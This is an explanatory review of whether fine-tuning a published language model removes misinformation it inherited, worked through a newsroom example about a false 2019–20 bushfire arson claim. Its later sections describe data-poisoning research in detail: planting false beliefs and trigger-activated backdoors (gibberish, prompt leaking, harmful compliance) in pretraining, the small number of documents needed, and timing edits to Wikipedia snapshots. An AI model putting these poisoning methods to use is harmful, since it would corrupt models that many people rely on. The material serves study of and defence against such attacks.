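# Training from scratch on one's own data or fine-tuning a published model: which removes inherited misinformation?

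## Published models and how they come to repeat falsehoods

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step on example text. Many developers publish a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and train further. This saves a great deal of work, but the new model inherits whatever the earlier training left in the weights, including errors, and researchers disagree about how fully further training can remove them. The alternative is to train a new model from scratch on one's own data.

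Suppose a newsroom wants an assistant to answer readers' questions. It downloads a published model, asks about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, and reads that police arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, took this false claim from Facebook posts of January 2020. In an update the same week, police distinguished 183 people facing legal action from 24 they had charged over alleged deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts to see what happened, which makes the claim a convenient example, but they do not suggest that any model in public use learned it from those posts.

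### How developers build a model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on more specialised material such as code and mathematics, then a short stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a newspaper article but has had little training in responding to a user.

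Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, computes the training error only on the assistant's replies, so that the model learns to write replies and not to predict what users will say. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often comes next. Each DPO example contains a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which does not use reinforcement learning, though many developers add a reinforcement learning stage afterwards. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing checkpoint further on a much smaller dataset, and the newsroom can apply both SFT and DPO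 to the model it downloaded.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 45 billion for post-training the whole family, about 130 times fewer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. The newsroom might manage a few thousand corrections. Those may well outnumber the passages that taught the model the false claim, because the claim appeared in only a small part of the pretraining data. The difference in scale is therefore a weaker reason than it seems to doubt that fine-tuning can undo pretraining. Tian and Rizoiu's false posts, for example, filled 100 passages, 1.76% of a training run of 256,000 tokens.

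Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. A 12,288 × 12,288 W₀ has about 151 million entries, while A and B with an inner dimension of 2 have 49,152 together. For GPT-3, the trainable numbers can be as little as 0.01% of the model. Experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* showed that such adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on data sets of the usual post-training size, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. A few thousand corrections would fit easily. But the frozen weights are unchanged, so subtracting BA restores the original model, including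 the bushfire claim.

Continued pretraining resumes the next-token training of an existing checkpoint on plain documents, such as the newsroom's own archive. It has two drawbacks. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, point out that specialised documents seldom repeat a fact and that a model does not reliably learn a fact that appears rarely in its training data, which is why developers often add paraphrases. A single accurate report on the bushfire charges in an archive may therefore change little. Continued pretraining can also make a finished assistant worse at following instructions. The pipeline in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of clinical models, addresses this by merging the newly trained weights with the original ones. If a newsroom is trying to remove something from the original weights, merging would bring part of those weights back.

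### What a downloaded model can carry over

An inherited behaviour is one that a fine-tuned model has because its starting checkpoint had it. The research describes three kinds, and a test that detects one can miss another.

In the bushfire answer, the model asserts the false claim to anyone who raises the subject. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced the same fault in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one of their models answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave false areas for both states.

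A model can also withhold or slant an account, by refusing to answer a question or by giving the arson theory three paragraphs and the drought one line. No single sentence has to be false, so a fact-checker going line by line may find nothing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which is censored partly in its weights and partly by filters that run around the model when it is deployed. A newsroom that downloads only the weights avoids those filters but still inherits the censorship in the weights.

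Some misbehaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which is a particular string or condition. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger string, and up to 100% of answers were gibberish when the string was present. Without it, the output was indistinguishable from that of clean models on their measure, so the newsroom could test for months and see nothing wrong. Most studies of poisoned training data use triggers, and their findings may not apply to plain false claims. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, a trigger meant to switch off safety training did not measurably survive SFT and DPO, but false beliefs planted without a trigger did.

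### Where the falsehood came from

Models most often pick up falsehoods from false text on the web. Somebody posts that 183 arsonists are under arrest, others copy it, and a crawler collects the copies. Models learn more from these posts than the number. Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts so that the count (24 or 183) and the wording ("charges" or "arrests for arson") varied separately. The arrest wording led models to assert arson arrests in 58.3% of answers when the count was the correct 24 and in 66.7% when it was 183, while the charges wording never did. A developer who cleaned a corpus by searching for "183" would miss posts that give the correct count but use the misleading arrest wording.

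Someone may also plant text to change the models that later train on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is practical. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site takes the periodic snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pretraining data of OLMo, an earlier model from the institute behind Olmo 3. An attacker could therefore alter about 0.27% of that data, more than the 0.1% Zhang and colleagues needed to plant beliefs. A newsroom using a published model cannot tell an attack from an honest error, though for a plain false claim the difference hardly matters. Triggers are different because they rarely get into a corpus by accident.

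The third origin is the first developer's own post-training. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and the pretraining data had omissions and norms of its own, so post-training is not the thin layer over a neutral core that people often picture. The replies used in post-training can also come from another company's model. Agaram's developers pretrained their model from scratch but mostly used Google's Gemma 4 to write the replies in the SFT data they generated. A slant in Gemma could reach a model whose pretraining corpus never contained it.

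What the newsroom should try depends on where the fault came from. If it came in during post-training, starting from the base model may avoid it, if the developer published one. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no released base model. If the fault came from web data, the base model has it too, and a new corpus collected from the web may reintroduce it.

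### What the newsroom can do

Corrective fine-tuning is the cheapest option. The newsroom writes questions and answers that contradict the claim and trains the model on them, perhaps through an adapter. The answers might explain that police charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires, and that the figure of 183 covers every kind of legal action. This method is easily confused with clean continuation, which is further training on text that omits the claim.

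Continued pretraining on the archive costs more, because it takes far more text, and it still starts from the inherited weights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The newsroom would have the downloaded model answer thousands of questions, throw out the bad answers, and train a different model on the rest. The appeal is that the second model sees only text that somebody could have checked. But if the second model is another published checkpoint, it has inherited misinformation of its own, and if it starts from random weights, it needs roughly as much text as pretraining does, which raises the cost.

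Pretraining from scratch on chosen data is by far the most expensive option. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including post-training, at about $2.75 million.

"One's own data" here means a corpus that the developer selected and can inspect. The developer need not have written any of it. By this definition nearly every downloadable model rests on somebody else's data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases, 27 of which offered weights but little else. Of those 27, 23 gave the size of the pretraining corpus. One met the criterion for disclosing public data sets, and none documented the mix of subjects or enough detail for an outsider to rebuild the data. (Failing a criterion meant that the documents fell short of it, and the developers may well hold the records privately.)

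The other 14 releases all let outsiders rebuild the data, though only three documented their mix of subjects. They offer a middle option. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) released their data mixtures and a checkpoint from every major stage. A newsroom that built on such a model could search the corpus for the bushfire claim and, if the claim entered late, restart from an earlier checkpoint. It could inspect the data but would not have selected it, so it would meet only half of the definition. The ability to inspect guarantees little by itself, because nobody reads seven trillion tokens and a search finds only what someone thought to look for.

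### How to tell whether the claim is gone

After any of these treatments the newsroom has to check the result. Four tests are available, and passing each one is stronger evidence of removal than passing the one before:

1. The direct probe. Ask how many people police arrested for arson in New South Wales that season.
2. Rewordings and other languages. Ask for a summary of the fires or a public briefing, and ask in every language the site serves, since corrections written in English may not carry over.
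3. Decisions that use the fact. Have the model do something that depends on the true number without asking for it, such as choosing between two headlines.
4. Relearning. Train the model further on unrelated material, as the newsroom will do anyway when it updates the assistant, and run the other tests again.

Reworded prompts already detect many repeated falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu gave 12 open-ended prompts, ten of which never mentioned arson, to models trained on the false posts. Of the 36 answers, 15 presented arson arrests as fact, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183; others gave 133, 18 or 13. A check for 183 alone would have missed the other eight.

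To test decisions, they built a game. A board shows eight cities, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions such as "is the capital of France one of these four?", and a fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of card. On direct probes, eight models trained on false capitals preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, yet in the game the false card won only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. The direct probes, which are the weaker test, therefore made the damage look larger. After correction, they made it look smaller. Models that had seen false statements in place of the true ones, and then trained on the truth, preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game they scored 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from blind guessing, while clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. That result comes from three runs of one model, and corrected models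 that had seen the false statements alongside the true ones still scored 82.7%. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) adds a check that the newsroom could include in this test, which is to challenge the model on its answer and see whether it changes it.

Relearning has the least evidence of the four. In their closest test, Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them for 2,048 more steps on clean text that left those countries out. The number of answers opening with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Nobody had corrected these models beforehand, so strictly this is persistence, not relearning. Still, it suggests that a falsehood may not wear off by itself.

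Published results on whether fine-tuning removes falsehoods disagree partly because the experimenters used different tests. An experimenter who only probed those corrected models directly would have reported a success, while one who tested the same models only with the game would have reported a serious failure. The results also depend on which models are compared. When Tian and Rizoiu gave the same correction to Llama and Gemma models, game play got worse even in the ones that had never been trained on a false capital. Without a clean model put through identical training, an experimenter would blame the misinformation for damage that the extra training did.

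## Theory and model internals: how fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour without erasing it

After correction, some of Tian and Rizoiu's models named the right capital when asked but still failed a game that depended on that fact. Fine-tuning may have changed which answer the models were most likely to give without removing what earlier training had put into the weights. Researchers have studied this possibility with mathematics and by looking inside trained models, though much of their evidence comes from small or artificial models.

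### What one training step changes

A model's layers turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, which researchers call features or a representation. The last layer converts the features into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, analyse a simplified model in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer, a matrix W. They assume that each kind of context, labelled h, has its own feature vector φₕ, and that these vectors have equal length and lie at right angles to one another. For the newsroom, a context can be a topic, such as the bushfire arrests. One step of training at learning rate η then changes the matrix by

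W_new − W_old = η Σₕ πₕ (qₕ − pₕ) φₕᵀ

Here πₕ is the share of the fine-tuning data that deals with topic h, qₕ holds the probabilities of the possible answers in that data, and pₕ holds the model's current probabilities. Multiplying by the feature vector of one topic gives the effect on that topic. Because the vectors are at right angles, the terms for all other topics vanish, which leaves

change in logits for h = c πₕ (qₕ − pₕ)

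where c is the learning rate times the squared length of a feature vector.

If πₕ is zero, answers on the topic do not change, however long training continues. In this simplified model, continued training on clean text therefore cannot affect the bushfire claim. This is consistent with Tian and Rizoiu's runs, in which false capitals survived training on clean text. Answers also stay the same when qₕ equals pₕ, so a newsroom that fine-tuned the language model on the model's own unedited answers would, on average, teach it nothing.

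Now suppose the model has two possible answers about the bushfires. It gives the false one, 183 arrests, a probability of 0.9 and the true one, 24 people charged, a probability of 0.1. Set c to 1 and let the fine-tuning data always contain the true answer. The gap z between the two logits starts at ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20. Each step lowers the false logit by πp and raises the true one by the same amount, where p is the current probability of the false answer, so the gap shrinks by 2πp. Treating the steps as continuous,

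dz/dt = −2πp, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Integrating from z = ln 9 down to z = 0, where the answers are level, gives

t = (ln 9 + 1 − 1/9) / 2π ≈ 3.09 / 2π

In these formulas, π is the topic's share of the data, not the circle constant. If the topic makes up 1% of the data, the two answers become equally likely after about 154 steps. At 0.1% this takes about 1,540 steps, and at 0% it never happens. The starting probability matters much less. If the model had initially given the false answer a probability of 0.99, 279 steps would have been enough.

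Progress slows once the true and false answers are equally likely, because the push from each training step is proportional to the false answer's remaining probability. With the topic at 1% of the data, cutting that probability from 0.9 to 0.1 takes about 660 steps, and cutting it from 0.9 to 0.01 takes about 5,300. At 0.01, an assistant that samples its answers would still give the false figure to about ten in every thousand readers who asked.

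### When topics share features

Real models do not have a separate direction for every topic. If the feature vectors overlap, the change for topic h becomes a sum of contributions from every topic in the data, each weighted by that topic's overlap with h. Fine-tuning can therefore affect a topic that never appears in the data if it overlaps with topics that do.

Suppose the fine-tuning data leaves out the 2019–20 fires but corrects a similar false claim about another fire, with the same two possible answers and the same starting probability of 0.9 for the false one. If the two topics' feature vectors overlap by half, then by the time the two answers about the other fire are equally likely, the logit gap for the 2019–20 fires has halved to 1.10 and the probability of the false answer has dropped from 0.9 to 0.75. If the vectors overlap by a tenth, it drops only to 0.88. A correction can therefore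 spread to a topic left out of the training data, but its effect there is much weaker.

Overlap can also do harm. If the archive covers a fire for which police did arrest arsonists, training on those stories would push the 2019–20 answer towards arson arrests. A similar effect may explain why Tian and Rizoiu's false capitals became more common during clean training, although nobody has tested this. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the same kind of spread in politics, where a stance on one topic carries over to others, and identifies two types of neuron to explain how a model links the topics.

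### Fast suppression and slow drift

Fine-tuning a real model changes the features too. To follow both the features and the output, Luo and colleagues invented a language whose structure they knew exactly. Each sequence of 16 tokens comes from a tree four levels deep, in which every symbol expands into a pair of symbols on the level below. In their main setting, each symbol has six permitted expansions, which work like synonyms. They pretrained a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 12.6 million parameters on the whole language, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six expansions. The other three were missing from the new data, but nothing in it penalised them.

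The deleted expansions soon fell from half of the model's output to nearly zero, but the model's internal processing of them changed little. When Luo and colleagues replaced a kept expansion in the prompt with a deleted synonym, the model's representation stayed almost the same. The model also still predicted the next token nearly as well as possible from prompts that contained deleted expansions. Both the similarity of the representations and the accuracy of the predictions eventually decayed, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

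They explain the two speeds by how weights move. Adam, the optimiser they used, makes each step about the size of the learning rate η. A weight that keeps moving in the same direction travels about ηt in t steps, while one that moves in random directions travels only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Across three learning rates, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time for the representations to decay scaled as 1/η². As a further check, they stopped the loss from further lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, and the representations decayed on the same schedule.

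So in these experiments erasure was a side effect of noise, and nothing in the training data was designed to cause it. If the same rule holds elsewhere, cutting the learning rate tenfold to protect the model makes suppression take ten times as long and erasure a hundred times as long. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, sped up erasure when it was strong enough. A pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented erasure, even though the output changed just as quickly. Merging the tuned weights with the originals, as the clinical models' pipeline does, would probably also preserve the old representations, for much the same reason.

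Luo and colleagues also resumed training on the full language and compared how fast the deleted expansions returned with how fast a model trained from scratch learned them. When training resumed after suppression but before the representations decayed, the expansions at the upper three levels of the tree returned faster than the new model learned them. Those at the lowest level always took longer, because training first had to undo the suppression. After the representations decayed, most of the advantage disappeared. The comparison comes from a single run.

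They found a similar pattern in ordinary text. They trained a model of about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after about that step. French came back at once if they restored it early, and much less readily if they restored it later. The loss on French sentences after French passages also rose quickly, although the English data contained no such passages, so the features overlapped.

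The slow stage was not very slow in this experiment. A hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, roughly 0.1% of the model's pretraining tokens, which a developer could easily train on. But the model was tiny by current standards, and it lost an entire language. On two published code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues saw the two speeds separate only in some cases.

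These results also may not apply directly to false claims. In most of the experiments, the fine-tuning data was a narrower version of the pretraining data and did not contradict it. The formula from the simplified model predicted the timing only for the lowest level of the tree, and Luo and colleagues call the higher levels an open problem. The experiment closest to a correction replaced all the expansions at one level with new ones. The model adjusted quickly at first, then learned the new associations much more slowly, and the probe could not show whether the old ones had gone.

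### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Luo and colleagues describe a suppressed behaviour as dormant until something revives it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that further fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a model as a file compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, so the compression a model achieves on a dataset measures how well it fits that dataset. Ji and colleagues then make several assumptions:

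- Text consists of binary tokens, so that a dataset forms a branching tree with a probability at each node. A model captures this tree down to some depth, and a larger model captures more of it.
- The datasets are distinct and statistically independent.
- The probabilities in every tree follow a Pareto distribution (a few large values and many small ones) with the same parameters for every dataset.
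- A model trained on several datasets fits their pooled distribution, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.

The theorem concerns a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller one for alignment (the post-training that makes a model safe and helpful), and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of their sizes. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, that ratio is about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to a stiff spring and a weak spring in series, where the same force stretches the weak one much further.

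The pooling assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because it ignores the order of training. Suppose a model saw 1,000 passages on the bushfire arrests and 900 were false. Under pooling, the newsroom needs 800 true passages to draw level. If the model saw a million passages in the same proportion, the newsroom needs 800,000. The last-layer formula gives 154 steps in both cases, because both models start at 0.9 and the formula uses no other information about earlier training. Real fine-tuning happens in sequence, as in the formula, but a claim that a model has seen a million times might be harder to change in ways that its current probabilities do not show. Independence is also a poor assumption for corrections, since a correction and the claim it corrects are about the same thing.

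The direction of the effect is also unclear. Ji and colleagues define their normalised compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a larger value should mean better compression, but in their next sentence they treat a smaller value as better. In their theorem, the normalised rate rises for both datasets. This means later fine-tuning improves the model's fit to the alignment data if the formula is right, and damages it if the sentence is right. The ratio between the speeds at which the two rates rise is the same either way, but it does not show that a model returns to its pretraining behaviour.

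In one of the two types of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during a single round of SFT and collected each snapshot's answers to the same prompts. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by margins of 0.0002 to nearly 0.1. They interpreted this as resistance to moving away from pretraining. But none of the three snapshots was the pretrained model itself. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the gap would look the same if earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers.

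In the other, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in checkpoints from later in pretraining, and it also appeared when they used DPO for the second stage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this work, attributes the fast fall to a restoring force that grows as a model moves further from its pretrained state.

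A simpler explanation is that the second dataset was the opposite of the first, so any model that learns at all would have moved that way. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the same pattern appeared. That fits elasticity, but it would also fit if whatever a model learned last from a small dataset is easy to overwrite. A relearning test on neutral text could distinguish the two explanations, but they did not run one. They acknowledge that their theory depends on the assumed Pareto distribution and that cost kept them from testing elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

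If they are right, fine-tuning should easily remove a slant from the first developer's post-training, while a falsehood from pretraining should keep coming back. Ji and colleagues suggest that cleaning the pretraining data would be an effective way to make a model easier to change later, but they do not think it is cost-effective.

### What researchers found inside fine-tuned models

In 2023, Samyak Jain and co-workers examined the internals of models that they had fine-tuned on small synthetic tasks. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) reports that they found fine-tuning had formed "wrappers" on top of the pretrained capabilities, usually in a small part of the network, and that a little more fine-tuning easily removed them. Those tasks were much simpler than answering questions about the news.

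Nuti and colleagues extended the idea to full-sized models. At each layer, they ran both the pretrained and the fine-tuned version on the same input and counted the difference between the two outputs as the contribution of fine-tuning. This split is exact for any two models of the same design, so it is not by itself evidence that the old capability is intact. But it let them turn the contribution of fine-tuning up or down. Increasing it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%, which suggests that those views came from the fine-tuning data.

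They also found that fine-tuning contributed much less when the input looked like web text than when it looked like a chat. If a newsroom corrected its assistant with questions and answers, the correction may therefore be weaker when the assistant continues a news story. The newsroom should also test it with the opening lines of a story about the fires.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for political slant in Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the base model with the finished assistant. Meta had trained the assistant with SFT, rejection sampling (training on the best of several generated answers) and DPO, but no reinforcement learning. Tam trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the assistant's activations (the model's internal numbers) for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe could tell which was which about 93% of the time.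 Its weights define a direction inside the model, and a text's position along that direction gives its partisan score.

She then ran 84 unfinished sentences through both models. The base model's completions often took sides. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice, and used "we" in one about the American Civil Liberties Union, a liberal group. Other completions described Medicare for All as a disaster and abortion access as a right. The assistant's completions were balanced on every political prompt, and the range of its scores was less than a quarter of the base model's.

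To help explain the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Five of these features matched partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. Some were active in the base model, but all five were exactly zero in the assistant on all 84 prompts. When she steered both models along two of these features as they wrote, the base model's political text became partisan, but the assistant's stayed balanced. In earlier work, however, she had steered the assistant along the full partisan direction and got partisan text. She concludes that preference training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

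There is good evidence that the assistant can still tell Republican from Democratic language, but weaker evidence that this amounts to a hidden slant. Knowing what each party says is different from agreeing with it, and a newsroom would want its assistant to recognise partisan writing. The probe also picks up style. The assistant's scores sat slightly on the Republican side although its text was balanced, and Tam attributes most of this offset to the average position of congressional tweets and much of the remainder to a feature for formal, numbered text. Because she trained the probe only on the assistant, she cautions that the base model's scores do not measure partisanship in themselves. She studied only one model, and she did not test her reasonable warning that a user's apparent politics might bring the partisan text back.

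Tam's results also affect how to test for slant. Many studies find that language models lean left, but these studies usually make the model agree or disagree with a statement. Tam's prompts allowed hedged answers, and the model gave them. The same model could therefore show a slant on a questionnaire but not in an open-ended test.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied published models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics, and found that Qwen3 models frequently state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. They chose these models because earlier research on lying used models that experimenters had trained to lie, and their lies may not resemble dishonesty that arises in ordinary development. The same doubt applies to Luo and colleagues' invented language.

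Probes are a poor guide to what such a model will tell a reader. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports how four models answered questions about Tiananmen Square in Chinese. One gave party propaganda, another gave facts, a third made things up and the last avoided the question. Linear probes showed with perfect accuracy, at every layer, that all four had recognised the question as politically sensitive. But probes that separate food from technology also score perfectly, because almost any two categories are easy to tell apart with few examples and thousands of internal numbers. Tam's probe is less vulnerable to this objection because she used a much larger set of tweets. If a probe found the bushfire topic inside the newsroom's corrected model, it would show only that the model recognises the topic, as all four of Frank's models did while giving different answers.

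## Experiments that plant a falsehood before ordinary fine-tuning

To test whether fine-tuning removes a false claim, an experimenter can plant one in the pretraining data, give the model ordinary post-training, and then test for the claim. The experimenter knows exactly what was planted and can compare the model with one trained the same way without the planted text. This method is expensive because every condition needs its own pretraining run.

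### Planting false beliefs during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues were the first to follow planted text from pretraining to a finished assistant. They used the Allen Institute's OLMo code to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run, from Dolma, the open corpus behind OLMo. For the poisoned models, the experimenters supplied 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) and scattered them at random through the data.

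The planted text consisted of short conversations. In one, a user asks whether Citroën or Renault offers better roadside assistance, and the assistant names Citroën. Zhang and colleagues drew up 50 comparisons between products, picking the favoured brand at random, and 50 between facts, always favouring the false answer. The false answers included the claims that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, that Europe is larger than Africa, and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. For each comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer for each side. The experimenters put 40 of these questions into the pretraining data with the planted answer and kept the other 10 for testing.

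This was a lot of text for each comparison, about a million tokens if the 100 comparisons shared the 100 million tokens equally. The published Citroën conversation is about 20 words long, so unless the others were much longer, each conversation must have appeared several hundred times.

The experimenters also formatted the planted text as chats in the styles of five existing assistants, such as Llama 3 and Gemma, because they assumed that an attacker would not know which format the developer would use later. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions in a chat, so a falsehood that appeared in the training data as a chat answer is probably more likely to be repeated in a chat than one that appeared in a Facebook post.

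After pretraining, every model received the same post-training. SFT used OpenAssistant, a collection of helpful conversations, and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset for teaching safe behaviour, with unsafe answers filtered out. DPO then used the same two datasets.

To test for a belief, Zhang and colleagues gave the model one of the ten held-back questions and calculated how probable it found each of the two prepared answers. They counted the attack as successful if

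p(planted answer | question) > p(opposite answer | question)

The two answers in each published example use the same words in a different order ("HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson", or the reverse), so neither has an advantage from being shorter or using more common words. Because the questions are new, a model cannot pass by repeating a conversation it has memorised.

But the test only checks which of two sentences is more probable under the model. A model that gave 2% probability to the false bushfire answer, 1% to the true one and 97% to saying that it does not know would count as believing the falsehood, though readers would rarely see it. A model that gave the false answer 40% and the true one 60% would count as sound, yet it would mislead two readers in five. The answer about Texas and California was open-ended, but it is a single example that the experimenters chose to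 illustrate the attack.

After SFT and DPO, poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The share of planted answers they favoured rose moderately, by at most about 25 percentage points in any model. For products, a clean model should favour the planted brand about half the time, because the experimenters picked it at random, so poisoning could have raised the share by at most about 50 points.

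Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model. They did not measure beliefs before post-training, because conversational questions are a poor test of a base model, and published only sample answers from that stage. In one, the 7-billion-parameter base model recommended HP printers over Epson, as planned. So the experiment shows that some of the planted belief remained after post-training, but not how much SFT and DPO removed, which could be anything from none to most of it.

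The last-layer formula predicts almost no change on topics missing from the fine-tuning data, which is a reason to expect that they removed little. Conversations chosen for helpfulness and safety seldom compare Mont Blanc with Everest, and they would seldom mention arson in New South Wales. A newsroom that gave its downloaded model ordinary post-training therefore probably wouldn't remove the bushfire claim.

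### Hidden behaviours and the dispute over safety training

Zhang and colleagues planted three other behaviours, each in a separate set of models. All three were backdoors, meaning behaviours that a trigger switches on.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies when the trigger was present |
| Repeating the prompt, which can expose private instructions | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models under a hand-written attack |
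| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| False or slanted comparisons | No | Planted answer favoured more often, by up to about 25 points |

They then repeated the gibberish experiment with less poison, at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the data. The behaviour still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is a million tokens. They chose gibberish because it was their most potent attack, so the minimum amount of text needed to plant a lasting false belief is still unknown and could be much more than a million tokens.

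The third attack's failure appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and co-workers found that safety training mostly could not remove backdoors. But Zhang and colleagues' models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request even before safety training, so SFT and DPO had almost nothing to remove. Zhang and colleagues first concluded that conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites this kind of backdoor, but they later withdrew that explanation. The trigger was still harmful, since prompts containing it often made the finished model write incoherent text.

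Hubinger and co-workers took pretrained models, taught them a backdoor by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and only then applied safety training. Their result therefore concerns backdoors that a model has already learned well. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider who can only slip text onto the web could teach a model a backdoor in the first place. For compliance with harmful requests the attack failed, at least with small models and 0.1% of the data poisoned. Neither experiment shows safety training erasing a planted behaviour.

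Backdoors also survive because safety training includes no examples of what to do when the trigger is present. The developer does not know that a trigger exists, so the training examples show good answers to harmful requests without it. Similarly, a developer who has not noticed a false claim does not know to write examples that contradict it. Correcting a known false claim is easier because the developer can write those examples.

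### How many documents it takes

Zhang and colleagues gave their doses as percentages, which makes attacks on large models look hard, because 0.1% of a corpus of several trillion tokens is several billion tokens of planted text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, regardless of its size. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and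 on double the usual amount of text, and ran every condition three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how surprising each token is on average, and it is very high for random text. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

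The two sets of experiments agree more closely in token counts than in percentages. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their attack failed at about 168,000 tokens and worked at about 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack was clearly effective at a million tokens but not at 100,000. The match is rough because Zhang and colleagues' figures are for finished assistants and Souly and colleagues' are for base models.

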